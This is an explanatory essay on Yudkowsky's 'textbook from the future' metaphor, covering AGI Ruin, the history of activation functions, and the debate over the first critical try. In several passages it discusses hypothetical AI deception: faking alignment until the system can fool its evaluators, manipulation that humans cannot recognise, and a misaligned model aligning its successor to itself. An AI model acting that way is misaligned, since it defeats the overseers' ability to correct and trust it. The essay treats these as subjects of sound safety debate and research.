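# Yudkowsky's "textbook from the future": the simple alignment methods we do not have

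## What Yudkowsky said and what he meant by it

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its builders intend. Researchers disagree about how hard it is, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the more pessimistic. He is an American writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. He expects that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all thinking tasks, would kill everyone if it were built with anything like today's knowledge.

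Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. He believes that simple methods exist that would work, but that people are not on course to find them in time. To explain how these beliefs fit together, he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future (the Textbook, for short) that contains the simple alignment methods that work robustly in practice. With a copy, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence within months.

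The image is easiest to understand alongside Yudkowsky's account of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and act across most domains as people can, will arrive. He gave that account in September 2021 in a text conversation with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI safety researcher, which MIRI later published. Yudkowsky supposes that once developers can scale AGI to dangerous levels, there will be at best three months to two years in which only a few groups have it. After that, too many groups will have it, and one of them will scale it too far. So, in his view, somebody must use that interval to perform a "pivotal act", a single large feat done with an AGI that stops anyone else from building one that destroys the world. He adds that if the feat didn't need a very powerful AI, people could do it now.

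His stock example is building self-replicating microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip that AI systems run on. He does not advocate this. He has another act in mind, one that would be easier to align an AI to perform but is just as far outside respectable politics. He uses the GPU example because it shows roughly how much power the job takes, and because he can tell anyone outraged by it that he has no plan to do it.

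### The conversation with Ngo

The earliest known mention of the Textbook came about half an hour into the conversation of 5 September 2021. Ngo had suggested that AIs might come to understand the world much better than people do but be much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He then asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone.

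Yudkowsky said that if proving theorems were enough for a pivotal act, it would immediately become the obvious line of research, though he still wouldn't know how to build a theorem-proving AI safely. More generally, he said his model ruled out "very very little". In his view, people would die because they could not do certain dangerous things correctly on the first try and before easier technologies spread and killed them anyway. He said that somebody with the Textbook, and its "simple robust solutions for everything", could write a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5.

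He added in brackets that the book would be full of advice like "use ReLUs instead of sigmoids", a reference to two formulas used in neural networks. It would leave out the clever-sounding ideas that work at subhuman levels and fail badly at superintelligent ones. He therefore uses "robust" to mean that a method keeps working as the system becomes more capable. Many methods might pass every test on today's systems and still be left out of the book.

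Later in the same conversation he imagined aliens who promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim in number theory whose proof is in dispute. He said humanity might then be able to survive by training a shallow system on enormous numbers of proof patterns and letting it search very deeply, without ever letting it grasp mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing he believed ruled it out. But no such aliens exist, and he could think of no pivotal act that consists only of proving a theorem. When Ngo tried to restate his position, Yudkowsky reminded him that much of his concern was with "what happens first", especially if AGI came soon enough to resemble modern machine learning, rather than with what could be done in principle.

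Yudkowsky mentioned the Textbook in passing in his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, to illustrate how little he meant to call impossible. He later asked readers not to summarize the dialogue by saying what his main idea or key point was, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have said other things to someone else. That seems a fair request, so the aside probably shouldn't be given much weight.

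### Why 2 + 2 = 5

Yudkowsky's arithmetic example makes a serious point, though nobody wants a superintelligence that can't add. He used the same false sum in another chat that month, with a group of mostly anonymous guests, and explained why it would be so hard to make a superintelligence believe it.

Imagine, Yudkowsky told them, that developers teach an immature AGI to take 5 as the sum of 2 and 2 in certain situations, and afterwards make it far more capable without training it again. He thought a generally superhuman version would very likely realize, in some sense, that SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 follows from the Peano axioms. These are the standard rules for whole numbers. They start from 0 and an operation S, "the next number after", so that 2 is SS0 and 4 is SSSS0. Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + Sb = S(a + b). Use the second rule twice and the first rule once, and you get

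SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0.

That is all it takes to find out that 2 + 2 is 4. The false belief would also spread to the rest of arithmetic. The axioms let you remove an S from both sides of an equation, and doing this four times turns 4 = 5 into 0 = 1, from which it soon follows that every number equals every other. A system that believed 2 + 2 = 5 and reasoned freely from it could no longer do arithmetic. The builder therefore has to preserve the error without damaging any of the reasoning that would expose it, and has to keep doing so as that reasoning improves.

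In Yudkowsky's explanation, training instills deep algorithms, which make the system competent across many problems, and a shallower patch on top of them that produces the wrong sum. He thinks the deep algorithms are likely to generalize better than the patch as the system grows. He expects the same with patches that people want. For example, developers might train an AGI, at a level where it can't fool them, to stop doing things they recognize as manipulative. He predicts that when the AGI is scaled up, its general ability to model people and search for plans will lead it to forms of manipulation that nobody can recognize.

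One guest objected that this depends on how deep the patch goes. A surface fix might fail this way, the guest said, but a system would need deep fixes, or a sound design from the start, to be useful on complex problems at all. The guest also expected warning signs well before systems reached a dangerous level of intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that stamping out such strategies while a system is dumb enough to be safe would not prevent them once it is smart, and that a very smart system would also have reason to hide what it was doing.

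Yudkowsky's argument is easier to make about arithmetic, where every competent reasoner ends up at 4 because 4 is the right answer. But "Don't manipulate people" is not a false statement, and a system can refrain from manipulation without contradicting itself. To extend the argument to manipulation, he needs the further premise, which he does state, that manipulating people is useful for many different goals, so a capable planner will keep rediscovering it. The guest answered that this depends on which goals the designers have given the system. The two did not settle the question, and neither had an experiment to cite.

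The example still supports Yudkowsky's point about the Textbook, because a false belief about addition is useless and about as unnatural as any belief one could ask a superintelligence to have. If the book's methods could make a superintelligence keep even that belief, they would give their user very fine control over what it thinks, and giving it the goals people care about should be easier.

### The claims of 2022

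Nine months later, Yudkowsky developed the image more fully in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which MIRI dates to 10 June. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, preceded by three points numbered -3 to -1. The Textbook appears in point -1, where he introduces it as the metaphor he "usually" uses.

Yudkowsky opens point -1 by saying that none of what follows is about anything being impossible in principle. He writes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing every simple method that works reliably in practice, they "could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months."

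Yudkowsky offers no calculation for the six months, and the figure is best read as "very quickly". It fits the timing he describes in *AGI Ruin*, where he repeatedly imagines a rival destroying the world six months or two years after the leading group could have done so. A method that took a decade to apply would be too slow. In June 2022 nobody knew how to build a superintelligence, aligned or not, so six months would be enough only if the Textbook also taught its readers how to build one, or if that part turned out to be easy. His phrase to Ngo, solutions "for everything", suggests that the Textbook would teach it.

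Yudkowsky also says in point -1 that none of the difficulties on his list would defeat "merely human science and engineering", given a hundred years and unlimited retries, so people could then manage without the book. Further down, he explains that with unlimited retries, people would go back four years and try again each time an AGI destroyed all the galaxies. After a century of this, they would know which bright ideas worked. This is plausibly the same hundred years as in the imaginary book's title, in which case the Textbook would contain what a civilization had learned from a century of being able to fail and try again.

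Yudkowsky calls it lethal that people have neither the textbook nor retries, and must find a method that works on the first critical try, meaning the first time they run a system able to kill everyone.

### How low he sets the bar

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is hard even by a low standard, which he sets out in point -2 of the essay. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out a pivotal feat of engineering with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He is not asking for a proof of safety, an AI that shares exact human values, or one that gives good answers to moral dilemmas on which reasonable people differ.

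This is a much weaker condition than the ordinary meaning of the word, which is that the system does what its builders intend. He thinks practically all the difficulty is in getting from near-certain extinction to anything better. After that, he says, slightly more effort would probably bring the risk under five percent.

The Textbook fits a little oddly with the low bar in point -2, because someone who can write a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5 has far more control than survival requires. People could meet that bar without most of the book. They would need only whatever part gets one dangerous system through one task with somebody left alive. Yudkowsky claims they are not on course to have even that part.

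### "Not presently on course"

Yudkowsky is particular about that wording. After the first conversation, Ngo wrote a summary in which Yudkowsky held that "our alignment techniques will not be good enough." Yudkowsky objected on 8 September that the techniques were "not presently on course to be good enough, missing by not a little", and that saying they *will* not be good enough amounted to "declaring for lying down and dying." Ngo changed the sentence to say that the techniques will be very far from adequate, and Yudkowsky objected the next day because it still contained the word "will". He wrote that on current courses of action, or anything close to them, people were well over an order of magnitude away from surviving, barring a miracle, but that this was the result of what people were doing and not inevitable. Ngo proposed adding "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky agreed.

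He made a similar correction that November to Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the debate for an alignment newsletter. Shah had written that people should expect catastrophe unless they found a way to constrain the goals an AI's plans aim at. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Yudkowsky asks for "by default" in place of that condition, because the condition specifies what a solution must look like. He doesn't claim to know that, and he doesn't want to rule out large parts of the space of possible solutions.

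Yudkowsky is still deeply pessimistic about where people are heading. According to MIRI's summary of his chat with the anonymous guests, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, he had no promising research ideas likely to change it, and success would need some favorable surprise that his model did not predict.

Yudkowsky does not predict that anyone will write the Textbook, and if the present course ends as he expects, nobody will be left to write it. The image also does not prove that alignment is hard, because it assumes that the methods are missing and slow to find. A person could accept that such a book is possible and still expect researchers to work out the important chapters in the next few years. Ngo told Yudkowsky at the outset that he was uncertain across a broad range of difficulties, and that on some of the most important variables the last decade's evidence pointed toward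 an easier problem. The image is consistent with Ngo's view. Yudkowsky gives his reasons for expecting difficulty in the numbered list that follows point -1, and those reasons have to be sound independently of the metaphor.

Yudkowsky keeps the conditional form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his September 2025 book with Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Its central claim, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything remotely like the present understanding of AI. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, in the book's online supplement, says that a much better understanding of intelligence and how to craft it is missing, and that scientists have made only a small amount of progress on this in seventy years.

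Yudkowsky and Soares use a different analogy for the same gap on another page of the supplement, *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*. An international collaboration of alchemists, they write, can't turn lead into gold any more than a single alchemist can. Like the Textbook, this analogy is about missing knowledge, and pooling the efforts of people who all lack it doesn't help. But it doesn't suggest, as the Textbook does, that the answer will be simple once somebody finds it.

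## Are the missing methods simple? The comparison with neural networks

Yudkowsky offers one historical example of a simple method that a field went without for decades: "use ReLUs instead of sigmoids", which he also mentioned to Ngo. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes for readers who know machine learning that sigmoids are complicated and fragile, while ReLUs are incredibly simple and work much better, yet most neural networks used sigmoids for the first decades of the field. He expects people to face the first dangerous AI with "metaphorical sigmoids".

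### What the two formulas do

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple formula, the activation function, to the total. The sigmoid is

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is

max(x, 0),

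which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

The choice matters because of how networks learn. Training changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the network's error. To calculate that effect for an early layer, the training algorithm works backward from the error at the output. At each layer, it multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the activation function.

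The slope of the sigmoid is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is largest at x = 0, where it equals 1/4. Ignoring the weights, ten sigmoid layers therefore shrink the signal passed back through them to at most 0.25^10 of its original size, about one millionth. At x = 5 the slope is already below 0.007. The early layers get almost no signal and barely learn, which researchers call the vanishing gradient problem. A ReLU with a positive input has a slope of 1, so ten of them in a row pass the signal back without shrinking it.

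In principle, large weights can keep the signal from shrinking in a sigmoid network. If every weight is 4 and every unit sits at the middle of its curve, where the slope is 1/4, each layer multiplies the signal by 4 × 1/4 = 1. But if the units' totals drift from 0 to 2, the slope falls to about 0.105, each layer multiplies the signal by 0.42, and ten layers cut it to roughly one six-thousandth of its original size. So "fragile" seems fair, but "complicated" is a stretch because the sigmoid's formula fits on one line.

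The ReLU also has weaknesses. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs, so a unit whose input is negative for every training example stops learning. Small weights can also still shrink the signal, by about a thousandfold over ten layers of active ReLUs if every weight is one half.

### Who found it, and when

Yudkowsky writes that the idea of ReLUs "wasn't discovered, validated, and popularized until decades later." He is right about the validating and popularizing, but the idea predates the sigmoid's dominance. Kunihiko Fukushima used rectifying units in *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements* (1969), when other networks mostly used hard on-off thresholds. Sigmoids became standard in the 1980s, when researchers adopted backpropagation and wanted a smooth curve with a slope everywhere.

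The sigmoid's main defect, vanishing gradients, was also already known. Sepp Hochreiter analysed it in his 1991 diploma thesis, almost twenty years before the ReLU came into wide use.

Three papers provided most of the evidence that rectified linear units (ReLUs) work well. Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2010), found that ReLUs beat the usual binary units at recognizing toy objects in photographs and at judging whether two photographs showed the same face. Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio tested ReLUs on four sets of images in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011). On a set of toy objects, their ReLU network had an error rate of 16.4%, against 19.3% for the network it was compared with, and it didn't use the separate pre-training stage that deep networks had seemed to need. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever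 and Hinton reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) that a four-layer network reached a 25% training error six times faster with ReLUs. Their full-sized network won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field switched to ReLUs.

The second and third papers compared against tanh, a stretched sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at its middle. Many practitioners had already switched to it. So the papers measured gains over a better function than the plain sigmoid in Yudkowsky's metaphor, and those gains are smaller than the factor of a million in the worked example might suggest. Learning six times faster is a big improvement, but the tanh network also learned.

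The corrected history arguably supports Yudkowsky's argument better than his own version does. The better formula was in print for about forty years, and for half of that time researchers also knew what was wrong with the one they were using. But nobody had shown that the better formula fixed the problem. Some of the Textbook's methods could likewise be in print already, without anyone knowing which ones they are.

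### How much of the credit belongs to the ReLU

Deep networks needed several other ideas before they trained reliably, and some of these mattered as much as the activation function.

The first was how to choose the starting weights. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues showed that, for ReLU units with n inputs each, random starting weights with a variance of 2/n keep the signal at about the same size from layer to layer. They used this rule to train a thirty-layer ReLU network that had learned nothing with an earlier rule designed for other activation functions.

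Another was normalization, which rescales the totals inside a network during training so that they stay in a useful range. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy tried it on a large image network in *Batch Normalization* (2015). With sigmoids, the network never did better than guessing among the thousand categories without normalization, but it reached 69.8% accuracy with it. The ordinary ReLU version without normalization reached 72.2%. This result probably fits the metaphor worst, because people could have kept their sigmoids and fixed something else.

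ReLUs alone did not make very deep networks work. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) reported that a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one, even on the images it was trained on, although both used ReLUs and normalization. The paper solved this with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that the signal has a direct route back, and used them to train networks of 152 layers.

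These additions are simple too. Someone with a one-page list of them in 1990 would have saved the field a lot of time, though 1990's computers would still have limited progress. So the history fits a textbook of several simple methods better than a single brilliant substitution.

Later language models have also moved from the ReLU to more complicated formulas. Many use the GELU, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in *Gaussian Error Linear Units* (2016). It multiplies x by the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Others, including Meta's Llama models, use SwiGLU, from Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). A SwiGLU unit computes two different weighted sums of its inputs, a and b, and outputs a × σ(a) × b. The sigmoid has thus returned as part of a formula that works better than the ReLU. Shazeer had no explanation for why SwiGLU and its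 relatives do well, and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence."

### Telling in advance what will last

Yudkowsky's September 2021 chat with mostly anonymous guests shows how hard it is to judge such things at the time. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, told him that he saw the dominant approach to AI as "a very temporary state of affairs". He meant the combination of large networks of ReLU units, hardware built for multiplying matrices, and training by gradient descent (the repeated small adjustment of weights) on big, noisy data sets. He called it "sloppy" and hoped the field would leave it fairly quickly.

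Omohundro reasoned that neural networks waste computation. Most weights are irrelevant to most inputs, but the computer does work on all of them, and training updates them even though most don't need updating for a given example. He thought precise, formal methods could remove this waste, and hoped the savings would lead researchers toward systems whose behavior people can prove things about.

Five years later, developers still build the leading systems from large networks trained by gradient descent on matrix hardware. Omohundro was right about some of the components. Many large models now use mixture-of-experts designs, which he mentioned and which run only a fraction of the network on each input, and many language models have replaced the ReLU with its successors. But the sloppy overall design has lasted, even though Omohundro, an expert who knew its faults in detail, expected it to be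 replaced.

Yudkowsky did not defend the package either. He agreed that more legible representations would be better, but thought they would require a "major total shift" in machine learning and would still leave the hard part unsolved. In the same chat, he admitted that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity it takes to produce systems that generalize. His surprise is some further evidence that problems in AI can have simple answers, and it also shows that he did not foresee this one, even though he bets on simple answers.

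### Simple, robust and recognizable

The Textbook is supposed to hold simple ideas that work robustly in practice. An idea can have one of these properties without the other, and neither guarantees that people would recognize it as right when they saw it, though the image of the Textbook can also seem to imply that they would. The sigmoid is simple to state but fragile in use. SwiGLU is more complicated and works well, and its inventor couldn't say why. The ReLU is about as simple as a formula can be, but it didn't look like an improvement beforehand. It has a kink at zero and no upper limit, and it is flat for half of all possible inputs, whereas the sigmoid is smooth and bounded and looks a bit like the firing rate of a nerve cell.

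Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he thinks the methods have to be robust and people can't pick out the robust ones in advance. His pessimism doesn't depend on the methods being simple, which is the hopeful part of his view. If they turn out to be long and complicated, they will take longer to find and apply, and his estimate of six months would be too short even for someone who had the textbook.

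When a sigmoid network failed to learn, the researcher saw a bad score, lost some computer time, and could swap the formula and run the test again. Even so, the field took decades to arrive at the ReLU. Failures of alignment may be harder to see and more harmful, in which case the ReLU example understates the difficulty. On the other hand, far more people work on AI now than in 1991, with far better computers, so forty years is a poor guide to how long the next such discovery will take.

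The example can't show that alignment has a simple answer. Yudkowsky picked it with hindsight from a field that had succeeded, and one could as easily pick problems whose best solutions are long lists of special cases. A better argument would start from alignment itself, and a reader offered the beginnings of one in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Part of the task is for an AI to find another agent and work out what that agent values. The reader thought this part should not be weird or complicated, because "agent" and "values" were natural concepts, tied to whatever makes minds work in general. Another reader replied that people are barely coherent, and that working out what a whole human brain wants could be vastly harder than doing it for a tidy optimizer. The first answered that if someone's preferences are only roughly defined, the AI need only infer them roughly. This assumes that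 a rough inference would be close enough on the things people care about most, which nobody in the exchange showed.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, pointed out that the Textbook can't contain a universal test that correctly determines whether any given AI system will behave safely. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no general procedure can check an arbitrary program for a nontrivial property of its behavior. Hubinger noted that this doesn't rule out checking a system for an internal feature that guarantees the behavior. The Textbook could therefore still explain how to build a system whose safety people can check.

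### What if there is no single problem to solve?

Another comment on the essay raises a different objection, that the metaphor misdescribes the subject. The commenter, probably the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, in whose thread the comment appears, argues that future AI will consist of many modular services, each only slightly more powerful than the last. In that case, the commenter writes, "there will not be one alignment problem, but many", and alignment will be continuous with ordinary engineering, "like cars and skyscrapers".

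The commenter points out that one can predict whether anyone will make cars by comparing what a car costs to build with what it is worth to buyers. Nobody asks how hard "the problem of building a car" is in some absolute sense. For AI, the matching question is the size of the "alignment tax", the cost of aligning a system. On this view, alignment involves safety principles, healthy norms and a lot of specific engineering issues that people deal with as they arise, and there is no missing secret.

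Yudkowsky did not reply directly to the comment, but he had answered a similar point in the 2021 chat. A guest told him that big problems are solved by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky said he suspected that the guest had longer timelines and a lower estimate of the total difficulty, and that he himself valued solving small problems over decades no less than the guest did. He expected people to end up facing a model that would kill everyone if turned up further, while standing on a pile of papers about small problems "that never got past 'small problems'".

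That reply concedes a lot. Yudkowsky's own wording is plural, "simple ideas" and "solutions for everything", and the Textbook could be a thick book of separate engineering fixes. The two sides disagree about whether each new system will be similar enough to the last one for the old fixes to work. One reader of the essay put Yudkowsky's side in terms of smooth and lumpy abilities. A smooth ability can grow bit by bit, like memorizing a larger times table, while a lumpy one is either present or absent, like seeing the axioms behind arithmetic. If the dangerous abilities are lumpy, engineers may learn little about the next system from a long run of successful small fixes. A participant in the discussion of *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that new catastrophic problems could appear at any step of a gradual process, but that this doesn't make them likely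 at the next step, especially if the last few steps brought none.

The objection seems right within its scope, so the engineers still need evidence about how AI systems change as they grow. The history of activation functions can't provide it, because a ReLU computes the same function in a network of any size, even one smart enough to notice it.

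## Why the missing book matters: one chance to get it right

Engineers usually get that kind of evidence by building the bigger machine and seeing what breaks. Yudkowsky thinks this stops working once an AI is powerful enough, because the failure that would teach the engineers something also kills them, along with everyone else. The Textbook would tell people what they could otherwise learn only from that failure. His argument in *AGI Ruin* comes down to five premises, though he doesn't list them in this form:

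1. Methods exist that would align a superintelligence.
2. On weak systems, methods that will fail later look as good as methods that will last.
3. Only use on a dangerous system reliably tells them apart.
4. The first failure on a dangerous system is final.
5. Nobody can wait for a clear answer, because rivals will be able to build the same thing within months or a few years.

If all five are true, people will choose their methods partly by guesswork, and everyone's lives will depend on the choice. Most of Yudkowsky's critics think he underestimates how much people can learn from systems too weak to kill anyone. Few of them deny that working methods exist.

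The builders of an AI could reach the first critical try without knowing it. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that its builders have authorized to make microscopic machines, but also one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if all the powerful groups hold back, weaker ones eventually catch up, so he thinks restraint only postpones the deadline unless progress in computer hardware and software stops everywhere. He adds that either a deadline with unlimited safe retries or a single try with unlimited time would be "terrifically humanity-threatening" by historical standards. That seems right about the single try but less convincing about the deadline, since engineers have met plenty of hard deadlines when they could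 fail and try again.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose aligning the first dangerous system takes ten independent choices, all of which must be right, and people get each one right with probability 0.8. The chance of getting all ten right is then 0.8^10, or about 11%. These numbers are made up and only illustrate the structure of the argument.

An 11% chance of success on a single try would be fine if a civilization could start again after each disaster. It would then succeed within twenty tries about 90% of the time, even if it learned nothing from its failures.

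Safe tests can make up for the lack of retries. If they raise the probability of getting each choice right from 0.8 to 0.98, the chance that all ten are right goes up to 0.98^10, or 82%. But if the tests work for only five of the choices, because the other five involve problems that don't appear in weak systems, the chance is 0.98^5 × 0.8^5, or about 30%.

If people could survive any one mistake, the original 11% chance would rise to 38%. If the choices tended to be right or wrong together, perhaps because they all depended on the same piece of understanding, the chance could be as high as 80%. Yudkowsky gives no such figures, and nobody knows the real ones. Still, most of his disagreement with his critics is about how many of the choices people can test safely.

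### How far safe tests carry over

Yudkowsky's doubts about safe tests begin with how developers train AI. Developers let a system act, score the result, and adjust the system to score better. They can't do this with lethal behavior, because it would kill them before they could correct the system. So they must train the system to behave well in safe conditions and rely on that behavior to last in dangerous ones. Researchers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distributional shift. It is a familiar cause of failure in much simpler systems, such as an image classifier trained on daytime photographs and used at night.

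He expects this shift to be large. Developers can run a small task a million times in simulation, but they can't run a thousand failed attempts at destroying every GPU, if only because people would notice. Greater intelligence is itself a shift, since a smarter system finds options that a weaker one never considered. Some problems are also unlikely to appear early. For example, an AI gains nothing by pretending to be aligned until it understands that people are judging it and is able to fool them.

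As a rough guess, Yudkowsky says that with no other information, one might assume this kind of deception is about the median alignment problem of superintelligence in order of appearance. Around half of the problems would then first appear after this deception does. In the illustration, the chance of success is 30% if safe tests can't reach those later problems.

Researchers can try to make the late problems appear early. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if they foresaw all of the problems, reproduced them, and found laboratory solutions that still worked on the real problems, but he writes that this "sounds possibly kinda hard". It is especially difficult to safely recreate a system that could overthrow its makers and knows it. Researchers can imitate the situation in a toy setting, but he expects training against bad behavior there to produce only local patches, which would almost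 certainly break inside a superintelligence.

Researchers now do a lot of this deliberate staging. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes research on "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, where fruit flies are a standard example. Researchers set up small environments in which a real model misbehaves, then see which remedies work. Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, calls these models "a testing ground for iteration". They show that researchers can produce some of the problems early. Yudkowsky doubts that researchers have produced the ones that matter, and nobody can check the list of problems against a superintelligence.

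### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often shifts from this to a different claim, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot, because they have toy models of alignment failures, theoretical questions to answer, and standards for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) that they can't yet meet but can work toward.

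The charge is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. But he gives that information very little weight, while Christiano gives it a great deal.

Christiano also denies that the shift has to be drastic. He doesn't think any foreseeable way of building AI would require developers to train a system at a low level of intelligence and then use it at a far higher one, because they can keep training it as it gets smarter. He expects early AI systems to do large projects by combining skills learned on smaller tasks, where feedback comes quickly. On this view, each step takes developers only slightly beyond what they have already tested.

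*AGI Ruin* partly answers this. However small the steps, one of them leads from a system that can't overpower people to one that can, and once it has overpowered them, nobody can correct it. If a model learned to hide its aims several steps earlier, later training scores only the behavior it fakes. Small steps make it more likely, but not certain, that people will notice something wrong in time.

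In response to the guess that half of the problems come after deception, Christiano says people can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it they die, and if they solve it they can go on to study the later problems. A reader of his essay added that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practice. Studying problems in advance works for those that appear while systems are still too weak to win. It helps less with any problem that first appears in a system that could win, and Yudkowsky thinks there are some.

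Christiano concedes a related point. People usually solve technical problems because their failures force them to, but he thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He expects this to make the institutional problem vastly harder but to affect the scientific one less. The same reader was less sure that companies could put the problem off, because many commercial uses might depend on solving it. For example, nobody would want a smart power grid that kept doing unsafe things.

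Two months later, eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions anonymously in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Every comment on the first critical try began with "mostly agree", but two called the point misleading and referred readers to Christiano. One respondent said that success might depend on holding capability back until people had got alignment right. Another noted that the claim is true by definition if "dangerous" means that failure causes extinction.

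The team agreed more about problems that appear only in dangerous domains, though respondents added that researchers could study similar examples beforehand. They disagreed about whether many problems would stay hidden until systems passed a threshold of intelligence. One respondent asked why developers would rely on good behavior carrying over to dangerous conditions when they could train for it there. Yudkowsky would say that developers can train in those conditions only until the first lethal mistake.

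The survey covered only eight people from one team, so it doesn't represent the field. It also acknowledges that people often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much risk followed from it, and that the ratings mixed the two. The survey is more useful for its list of open questions, including whether capabilities will grow smoothly and whether AI will become useful for alignment work before or after it becomes good at deception.

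Smooth AI progress so far wouldn't rule out a sudden jump later. In the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a participant describes gradual, predictable improvement and then, unless somebody intervenes, a jump to superintelligence. In this scenario, the jump comes once AI can do research on its own, because it may be hard to stop at a system that can do that but isn't yet much more competent than people. Christiano could then be right about the years before that point even if Yudkowsky is right about the months after it.

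### Would new capabilities break old methods?

Yudkowsky expects capabilities to grow quickly at some stage and to break many safeguards at about the same time. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, and for most of human history their behavior served that goal fairly well. Then technology advanced very quickly by evolution's standards, and people invented contraception. He considers this the only observed case of an optimization process producing general intelligence, and the intelligence stopped serving the goal of the process.

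Christiano finds the analogy weak because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He prefers to compare developers to animal breeders. He thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly ones carefully continued the breeding, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

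Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, responded to a podcast interview in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He expected future advances in AI capability to resemble past ones, which had not completely broken the alignment techniques in use at the time.

Pope's record of methods surviving each new generation of AI seems to be some evidence that methods last. That evidence gets weaker as systems become able to do things that none of their predecessors could. It's true that every past advance involved a system that couldn't kill everyone, so the record doesn't include the case in dispute. But that would still be true after another fifty such advances. If even a long run of surviving methods is no evidence, Yudkowsky's position is almost impossible to test before someone builds a system that could kill everyone.

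### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Developers now have much more capable systems to examine. Hubinger thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but he expects alignment to become substantially harder. He wrote this in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for his colleagues.

*Alignment is not solved*, an essay by another researcher in the field, gives one reason for expecting this. People can still understand what models produce, and they depend on this to make training data, review transcripts and measure progress. Once people can't follow what models are doing on many tasks, the essay argues, a lot of current approaches will stop working in the same way. Developers would be trying to improve a score on a test they couldn't inspect and didn't fully trust.

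A reader of Hubinger's essay responded hopefully that each aligned model can help align the next. A new model is less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so the older model can supervise it and help give it good values early on. The reader compared this to a proof by induction. If one model is aligned, and every aligned model can produce an aligned successor, the whole series is aligned. The reader also thought that no new model would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so people could fail many times and learn from their failures.

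Hubinger called this the main hope and thought it had a reasonable chance of working. But a proof by induction requires the step to hold every time, and each handover succeeds only with some probability. If that probability is 98% and nobody repairs the failures, the chance that all ten handovers succeed is 82%, as in the illustration. Hubinger also reported that people at Anthropic still rely heavily on their own direct review to catch problems.

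He also worried that the gap between each model and the next would keep growing. Another participant questioned this because the best scores on ratings that compare models with each other have been rising at a fairly steady rate, which suggests gaps of constant size. Hubinger pointed to measurements by METR, a research group, showing that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles at regular intervals. The doublings come at a steady rate, but each one adds more hours than the last. These measurements don't directly show how hard it is for one model to supervise the next, so the argument about the size of the gaps remains open.

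Hubinger agreed with the reader that a single new model probably couldn't take over the world. He was more worried that a misaligned model would help design its successor and align that successor to itself. If so, the critical try could be an ordinary-looking model release, and people might not learn for some time that it had failed.

Other researchers are less worried about the default outcome. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin that he saw "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems would end up with catastrophically different goals by default. He still thought there were suggestive arguments, good enough to justify a significant effort to prevent that outcome.

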